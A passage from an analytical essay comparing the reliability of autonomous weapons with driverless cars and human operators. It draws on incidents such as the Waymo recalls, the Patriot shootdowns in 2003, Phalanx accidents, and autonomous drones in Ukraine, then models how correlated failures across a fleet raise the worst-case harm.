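Other failures followed as the cars went to new places. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on faster roads the cars might slow down for standing water without stopping. Waymo restricted their use in bad weather the same day and recalled 3,791 cars. It then recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways,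 which had happened at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had a fix.

Waymo has responded sensibly by keeping its cars away from conditions they can't handle, but it learned these limits from incidents on public roads. Its main safety comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway failures.

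The school bus problem has lasted longer. When an American school bus stops and flashes its red lights, other drivers generally have to wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past anyway. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was still crossing the street. The software may have treated the bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops and then goes, although Waymo has not confirmed this.

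Waymo finished updating the 2,895 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo told them of a fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after it. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

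Airlines repaired most of the A320s in 2025 by restoring software that had worked before. Waymo presumably needed its cars to do something new, and sending new software to the whole fleet is much easier than making sure it solves the problem.

People also drive into floods and pass stopped school buses, so these errors are more like human ones than hitting a chain is. They matter partly because most of them don't show up in crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't raise the crash rate, even if passing buses often enough would eventually lead it to hit one.

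In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators had yet to examine that claim.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, so it drove forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

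Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have stayed put or got out to look. Cruise's software wasn't designed to handle this situation because it had no way of recognizing that a person was under the car, and pulling over added to her injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere. Teoh and colleagues list the accident as one of two that were enough to shut down driverless programs and reduce public confidence. The reaction may have been stronger than the accident alone would have caused, because Cruise had also failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

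But Cruise's ordinary record was also poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the companies' crash rates in San Francisco after Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Waymo's rate was below the paper's benchmark for human drivers, and Cruise's was well above it. The two companies were doing the same job in the same city, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe another company's cars are, let alone how reliable another company's weapons are.

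### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo ran about 1,000 cars in the city, and many of them stopped in the street. Cars froze in the middle of rides (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). Some stopped inside intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (AP, *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

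Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

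The system was therefore designed to handle one dark traffic signal, but not thousands at once. Testing a single car at a single intersection would probably have found nothing wrong, because each request for help was reasonable and the trouble came from the number of requests.

The power cut also disrupted cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles. During the outage, some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research center on technology law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

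Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then planned an update to make the cars cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should prevent another backlog, but the cars will also make more decisions without a person checking them.

### When a driver has to take over

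Most automation on the road is Level 2, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. They are more like a supervised weapon than Waymo's cars are.

Supervising a car that nearly always drives well is dull. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. NHTSA found the same problem when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. In April 2024 it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. Tesla had by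 then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings.

Professional supervisors have failed in the same way. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's weak safety practices.

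These cases don't show that cars with driver assistance crash more often than other cars. Tesla accounts for most of the reported crashes involving such systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Nobody publishes the mileage needed to compare crash rates properly.

Insurance claims give indirect evidence. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, compared Waymo's cars with all human-driven cars and with the newest ones, many of which have aids such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 percent fewer than the newest ones. These figures imply that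 the newest human-driven cars had about 20 percent fewer such claims than the average.

Differences in who buys new cars may explain some of that 20 percent. Even so, on these roads a person with some help from a machine seems to do a little better than a person alone, and Waymo's cars do much better than either. This is evidence against assuming that a person and a machine together are always safer than the machine alone. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because automatic braking helps someone who is already driving, whereas the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has time to consider each target before approving it.

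### What stopping would mean for a weapon

Driverless cars also have a simpler goal than weapons. A car should avoid hitting anyone, while a weapon has to hit some people and spare others, so only the weapon needs to tell a soldier from a nurse.

When Waymo's software is uncertain, the car can usually slow down, request help or stop. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is to hold its fire. A drone could also fly home or land, and a missile already in flight might disarm itself or steer toward empty ground.

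None of this helps if the machine doesn't detect that anything is wrong, as with Simpson's overconfident target recognizer. Waymo's cars failed to stop for the chains because the software had not detected them.

Holding fire can also be the dangerous choice, as it is on Montgomery's imaginary destroyer. This complicates Lewis's advice to start with settings such as air defense, where doing nothing is most likely to get one's own side killed.

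A car or weapon needs a radio link to ask a person for help. San Francisco's networks failed by accident, but an enemy would jam a weapon's link on purpose, and militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they can work without one. Designers then have to decide what the weapon does when nobody answers. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it by jamming the radio, but if it attacks anyway, the person is no longer a safeguard.

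An enemy could also try to trigger the safe default directly. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. If a weapon held its fire whenever it detected a red cross, enemies would soon paint red crosses on their tanks, although that is a war crime. The weapon's owners would then be tempted to remove the rule, which would leave real ambulances unprotected.

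Even a well-chosen default action may come too late. A car at 17 mph can stop within a few yards, but a munition in its final dive has perhaps a second or two to turn away, and it must still land somewhere.

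## The record of weapons that already choose targets

For more than forty years, armies and navies have had weapons that can pick their own targets, and some of the failures are public. The best-documented failures happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computers classify the objects the radar detects as, for example, aircraft or ballistic missiles, and show each one as an icon on the operators' screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In a process called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery also sends each aircraft a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves. In automatic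 mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Patriot batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the HARM does.

### The British Tornado

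Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began descending from about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's computer labeled it an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

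*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. Two were mainly technical. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available around the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning.

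The other causes were human and organizational. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and knew little about the air traffic around them. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots might fire. The crew had been trained to trust the system and fire early, and they did. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

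The inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a cause. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a full link to headquarters, not that a computer decided to fire. Scharre says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and an operator authorized the shot. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

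The Tornado shootdown was a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon, in which the Patriot made the mistake and its operator failed to prevent it. It still counts against autonomous weapons, because a Patriot with the same criteria and no operator would also have fired at an aircraft that did not answer identification signals, and probably sooner.

### The Navy F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April a Patriot hit his F/A-18 near Karbala as he returned from a mission, killing him.

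The fullest public account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. According to Hawley, commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by keeping the launchers on standby because they wanted someone to take a second look before any launch. But they left the batteries in automatic mode, so only standby stopped them from firing.

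Then the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile used its own radar for the last part of its flight and, with no ballistic missile to detect, apparently locked on to White's jet.

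The machine produced the false track, launched a missile without further command and steered it toward the wrong object. The human errors were a safety arrangement that worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in, and then the order. An Army board blamed the officer for not stopping the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unwarranted.

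Central Command's inquiry instead found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley himself had written ten years earlier, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". If the computer mislabeled a real aircraft, it made much the same error as with the Tornado, but if it reported a missile where there was nothing, narrower criteria for recognizing missiles might not have helped. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still could not explain why the missile hit the jet. The inquiry's findings took more than 20 months to come out, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

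According to Hawley's later account, nobody on the ground meant to fire at anything when White was killed, so his death is much closer than the Tornado crew's to the failure that critics of autonomous weapons fear.

Hawley thinks the automatic mode never suited Patriot. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, without checking whether it suited the conditions Patriot would face. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and the radar picture is more ambiguous.

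After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' fire, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion.

### Two in eleven, or two in millions

Scharre counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, of which two were fratricides, or 18 percent. Army investigators called this rate "unacceptable".

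The Defense Science Board's report supports the count. It lists nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them confirmed successes and one a probable success, and two firings at coalition aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine successes out of nine against the missiles. The 18 percent rate is based on engagements, and a count of volleys might give a different rate. The board's appendix lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so the batteries apparently fired at least 15 volleys.

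These two shootdowns were few compared with the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and a single flight could pass several batteries. The board put the Patriot force at about 60 firing units (the Army counted 54 batteries) and estimated that the opportunities for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft were "in the millions".

| Denominator | Number | Rate of friendly shootdowns |
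|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 18 percent |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Friendly aircraft observed by a battery | 2 million, for example | 1 in a million |

These rates can all be correct because they measure different things. The 18 percent is the share of targets Patriots fired at that were friendly, while one in a million is the chance that a Patriot would fire at a friendly aircraft it had observed. The two differ so much because the batteries faced about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

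Suppose Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and still shot down the same two friendly aircraft. Fratricides would then be two of 902 engagements, or about 0.2 percent, instead of two of 11, or about 18 percent. The rate would fall even though the batteries were no better at recognizing friendly aircraft.

The smallest rate may not be the fairest, because most of those millions of observations were probably easy, such as an aircraft flying past at a distance with its IFF working. Only a few would have involved a silent aircraft descending toward the battery. The rate in those cases must have been much higher than one in a million, but nobody has published how many hard cases there were.

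The comparison should also include the nine missiles, none of which damaged anything or killed anyone on the coalition side. The Army says the Patriots "undoubtedly saved many lives", which is plausible, though the number is unknown. The batteries may have prevented much more harm than they caused and still had an error rate that their commanders found intolerable.

The danger predated 2003. Hawley's 2007 report says that earlier operational tests had shown that the system confused different kinds of target, and batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Scharre wrote that the Army had since corrected the problems, but a year later Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

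### Guns that fire by themselves

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barreled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a Swiss-designed Oerlikon, could aim and fire under computer control. It swung to one side and fired along a line of other guns and their crews.

South Africa's defense ministry announced in 2008 that the accident happened because a small pin in the gun's mechanism had broken. If that is right, the failure was mechanical, not a software error in identifying targets, although the power that moved and fed the gun made the failure deadlier than it would have been with a gun that soldiers turn by hand. Journalists had at first suspected the computer, and people still cite the accident in arguments about killer robots.

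The Phalanx is a short-range defensive gun for ships, with its own radar and an automatic mode. In October 1989 the USS El Paso used one to shoot down a target drone in an exercise off the American east coast. As the drone fell toward the sea, the gun still classified it as a threat and fired again. The rounds hit the bridge of another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew toward the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and a few rounds struck the Missouri.

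In June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was clear.

The Jarrett accident is the only one of the four in which a machine plainly selected the wrong object. The Phalanx gun on the El Paso selected the right object but did not account for what lay behind it. Soldiers learn on their first day at a rifle range to check what is behind a target, but the Phalanx would do so only if its designers had built in that check.

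Accidents with these guns seem rare, considering how many ships have carried them since about 1980. But crews keep them out of automatic mode most of the time, and navies do not publish how long the guns spend in it. Years of service are therefore a poor measure of how much opportunity there has been for accidents in automatic mode.

### USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet returned to its aircraft carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

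The US Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The Gettysburg had been defending the carrier's group against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and its crew mistook the two jets for anti-ship missiles. The investigation found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his decision to fire was wrong, given the information available on the ship. It also found that the crew had trained too little with the rest of the group and had not challenged the captain forcefully enough. Problems with the ship's systems for identifying and tracking friendly aircraft also contributed.

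The Gettysburg has the same basic combat system, Aegis, as the Vincennes, and in both cases a captain gave the order. Optimists about autonomous weapons can fairly count both as human errors. Their remedy is to let the computer decide, but on the Gettysburg the computer's information about who was friendly was one of the things that had gone wrong. IFF problems also contributed to the loss of the Tornado 21 years earlier. The Defense Science Board complained that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

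Another case comes from the war with Iran. On 2 March 2026 Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command did not explain in the announcement who or what had misidentified the jets, and some journalists later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was to blame, not a missile battery. A pilot's mistake would be a human error, but a battery's could be a human or a machine error, as the two Patriot cases show. The announcement alone therefore gives little support to either side of the argument.

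### Hit rates in Ukraine

There is much more data on drones in Ukraine, though most of it concerns a narrower task. Many small attack drones have terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the picture and steers the drone through the last few hundred meters, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target.

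Without such guidance, drones often miss because of jamming and pilot error. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defense companies, told Reuters in 2024 that most units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that new pilots might manage only 10 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Makarchuk expected AI to raise the hit rate to about 80 percent. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise it from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

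The software helps a lot according to all of these claims, but the size of the gain differs. An army whose hit rate rises from 50 to 80 percent needs about a third fewer drones for each hit, while one whose rate rises from 15 to 75 percent needs a fifth as many. The figures come mostly from officials, soldiers and companies on one side of a war, some of whom want to promote the technology, and none is based on a published count of launches and hits. Units may also save their guided drones for clear targets, which would make the guidance look better than it is.

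Even if the best figures are right, they measure precision, not how often a drone would mark the right object by itself.

### Drones that chose for themselves

Reports of drones that select human targets without a pilot are much rarer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed a one-off battlefield test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

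Such a broad instruction makes reliability almost impossible to judge. If everything in an area is a target, the drones cannot pick the wrong one, and sparing civilians depends entirely on whoever chose the area. Nor can a hit rate be calculated from two deaths and ten drones, because a single drone can kill two people and some of the others may have hit vehicles or trees.

Ukraine has since tried a more selective system. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, told The Times that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in occupied Crimea in recent months, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026). He said they attacked fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians died. This is the most favorable claim anyone has made for such drones in combat. But Fedorov speaks for the side that launched them, and Russia controls Crimea, so Ukrainian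 investigators could not easily check his account.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone that looked like a model airplane attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), who investigated the attack for the New York Times, writes that the drone was navigating toward a gas station when it hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, later died of their wounds.

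Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it got close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognize from training images. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian report on the Times investigation, attributes this account to drone experts and Ukrainian military officials.

If they are right, the drone failed in flight, not in selecting its target. Nothing suggests that the software mistook Bubynets or the men for propane tanks or any other target. The drone seems to have been heading for what its makers had trained it to hit, but a wall was in the way. A remote pilot might have seen the wall and gone around it, but pilots also crash many of their drones.

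A more reliable drone might not have spared the three victims. It would have reached the propane tanks, and a gas explosion at a city gas station could have killed more people than died at the wall. People put civilians in danger by choosing the gas station as the target. In that respect the attack resembles the strike on the school in Minab more than the Patriot shootdowns.

The evidence that no pilot was steering comes from the wreckage, which contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board. The drones found in the city had no antennas, so Ukrainian commanders inferred that nobody could have been controlling them by radio. Bondar told the Times that the computer was the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing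 civilians. The inference that no pilot was steering seems sound, but one side of the war collected the wreckage, and it is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what its software calculated in its last seconds.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both call the drone fully autonomous. The drone did make the final choice, since no person had picked out a tank. But its operators chose the one gas station it would attack, so it had much less freedom than the Harpy has.

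Russia tested these drones from May to July, according to Censor.NET. Nobody outside Russia knows how many it launched or how many hit their intended targets, so one flight that ended at a wall is very weak evidence of how often such drones fail.

### American tests in 2025

Test failures should be easier to learn from, because the military that owns the weapon controls the conditions and can recover the wreck. But the public learned of several American failures in 2025 only through journalists.

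Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain went into the sea but survived. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error.

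The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen drone boats had rejected their commands and gone into idle during another test off California in May, which used software from Anduril, an American weapons company. The software idled the boats as a precaution, but drifting boats endanger other vessels, and sailors warned afterward that somebody could have died. Waymo's cars created a similar hazard when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut. The newspaper also reported that a test of an Anduril interceptor, which destroys other drones by ramming them, had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

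Anduril replied that the newspaper had picked out a few setbacks, and that a company developing weapons quickly has to test constantly and expects to fail often. This is reasonable, since a test that never produces a failure is probably too easy, and it is much better for a boat to stop responding off California than in a battle. But how reassuring the reply is depends on whether the company finds and fixes each fault before the Navy relies on the boats, which the reports could not show.

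These failures involved steering, communications and control, not the choice of a target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia and the broken pin in South Africa were similar cases. In the public record, failures of these more basic parts are at least as visible as software's failures to tell a soldier from a civilian, which arguments about autonomous weapons concentrate on.

### People in the same wars

To decide whether any of these weapons is more reliable than a person, researchers would need to compare it with people doing the same task under the same conditions. The closest comparison from the 2003 war is the attack at Nasiriyah, where American A-10 pilots fired on a company of marines on the same day, local time, that the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. Eighteen marines died in the fighting. Central Command attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire, but could not determine whether the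 A-10s or the enemy had killed the other ten. It also found communications problems and a changed battle plan, and concluded that the pilots had "acted appropriately based on the information they possessed", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). Central Command reached nearly the same conclusion about the Patriot crew.

The A-10 pilots may have killed more people in one attack than the Patriots did in the whole invasion, but the pilots were supporting troops in a firefight, while the Patriots were scanning for missiles. Nobody has counted how many times A-10 pilots saw a friendly unit and correctly held their fire, so there is no figure to compare with the Patriots' millions of observations. The day after the Tornado went down, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his jet. The pilot made that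 mistake in response to the radar, so it was not purely a human or a machine error.

Secrecy makes the gaps in the record worse. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and so are the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry. The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. Armies investigate when they kill their own pilots, because they know at once that something has gone wrong and the families want an explanation. If an autonomous drone destroyed the wrong truck behind enemy lines, its operators might record the strike as a success. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia became known because the drone crashed in a city where Ukrainian investigators could collect the pieces.

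A single Patriot battery could provide a matched comparison, because the same equipment can work with or without an operator's approval. Hawley took part in studies of the automatic mode before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984. They suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army initially told crews not to use it. Attitudes changed after the Gulf War of 1991, when batteries in automatic mode engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for operators to handle one by one. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot shot one down, and by Hawley's account the Army took this as a reason to trust the automatic mode.

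## Whether one fault can strike many weapons at once

Every Patriot battery in Iraq presumably used the same overly broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, so any of them might have mistaken a returning Tornado for one. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot, which nobody could watch or stop, might have destroyed many more friendly aircraft.

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. But if a whole fleet failed together, it could kill large numbers of civilians or friendly troops, or start a war.

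### Four ways to attack a radar

How much damage a weapon could do depends on its warhead size, the kind of target, its rate of attack, its ammunition, its range and how long people take to stop it. To show how much these factors matter, Scharre compares two existing weapons that attack radars, the HARM and the Harpy, with two hypothetical reusable drones that do the same. He supposes that all four have the same sensor and recognition software, and that the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

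| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The pilot | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A controller approves each one | Hours | One, if the controller then notices the fault |
| Autonomous drone | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is in its narrow field of view during its short flight. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for a radar. Operators can stop launching either weapon, but they may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. The autonomous drone can search as freely as a Harpy and carries multiple missiles.

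The drone also returns to base, so commanders can send it on patrol before a war has begun, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack. A faulty drone that fired during a crisis could start the fighting, which would be far worse than destroying the wrong radar during a war.

Scharre doesn't turn these factors into a formula, but a rough one would be:

damage potential = *h* × the smaller of *A* and (*r* × *t*)

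Here *h* is the harm from one wrong attack, *A* is the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for, *r* is how many attacks it makes per hour, and *t* is the number of hours before someone stops it. If the same fault affects *N* weapons, the result is *N* times as large.

Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, attacks twice an hour, and kills three people with each wrong attack. If a supervisor stops it after an hour, it makes two wrong attacks and kills six people. If jamming cuts the radio link for ten hours, the drone has time for 20 attacks but runs out of missiles after eight, so it kills 24. Fifty such drones could kill 1,200 people. Fifty Harpies with the same warhead could kill 150, because each Harpy can attack only once.

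The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, because it assumes that every attack is on a wrong target and that enough such targets are within reach. It also leaves out how likely the fault is, so a weapon with a huge damage potential could still be the safer choice if mass failures were rare enough.

### A thousand weapons

If an army uses 1,000 autonomous weapons in a campaign and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target, the army should expect ten errors on average, whether or not the errors are related. But it can infer very little about the worst case from that average.

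If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between 4 and 17. The chance that all 1,000 weapons will fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to require planning.

Now suppose the whole 1 percent comes from a single cause that affects every weapon or none. Then 99 campaigns out of 100 have no errors, and the remaining one has 1,000.

Real weapons would probably have both shared and independent risks of failure. Suppose each of 1,000 weapons has a 1% chance of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from a cause common to all of them while the rest is independent. There is then a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the weapons fail, and otherwise about nine fail.

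| | Usual result | Rare result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, independent errors | About 10 errors | Almost never far from 10 | 10 |
| Machines, one common cause | No errors | 1,000 errors, once in 100 campaigns | 10 |
| Machines, a tenth from a common cause | About 9 errors | 1,000 errors, once in 1,000 campaigns | 10 |
| People, independent errors | About 20 errors | Almost never far from 20 | 20 |

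The last row assumes that people make twice as many errors as machines, but independently. If 1,000 errors at once are 1,000 times as bad as one error, the machines are better in every version of the example, because they average ten errors and people average 20. People can still be preferable in two situations.

A mass failure may do more harm than the same errors would do separately. Let *M* be the number of separate errors that would be as bad as one mass failure. When a tenth of the machines' risk is common, their average harm is about 9 + *M*/1,000, compared with 20 for people. People are then the better choice if *M* is more than 11,000, which means each error is more than 11 times as bad in a mass failure as it would be alone. When all of the risk is common, the machines' average harm is *M*/100, and people are the better choice if each error is more than twice as bad.

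The argument from mass failure seems stronger when the main danger is losing one's own forces or starting a war than when it is killing bystanders. An air force can lose 20 aircraft to friendly fire over a campaign and keep fighting, but losing 1,000 that way in one night could make it lose the war. For civilians, 1,000 deaths in one night are not obviously worse for the victims than 1,000 deaths spread over ten years.

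The army may also have underestimated the chance of the common fault, which it put at 0.1 percent per campaign. If harm simply adds up, people are better once that chance is above about 1.1 percent. Even at 1.1 percent, the army would have a one-in-three chance of completing 100 campaigns without a mass failure, so a long clean record could easily mislead it.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because a shared fault makes all the weapons fail at once only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. Every copy of a target recognizer might mislabel a farm truck carrying a drainage pipe, but only the copies that fly over such a truck will make the mistake. If one weapon in 100 flies over one, there will be about ten scattered errors, just as if the weapons failed independently, and the army can withdraw the rest once it notices.

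Some triggers reach every copy of a system at once, such as a date, a lost satellite signal or new software. The eight F-22s crossed the date line together, and a single power cut stalled many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco. An enemy can also supply the trigger. If he discovers a decoy that fools a weapon, he has good reason to keep it secret until a large attack, when it will fool the most weapons.

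### The CrowdStrike update

Everyday software usually runs for months without a serious problem, which is why people trust it. The same was true of Falcon, a program made by the American company CrowdStrike that watches computers for signs of hacking. On Windows computers, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

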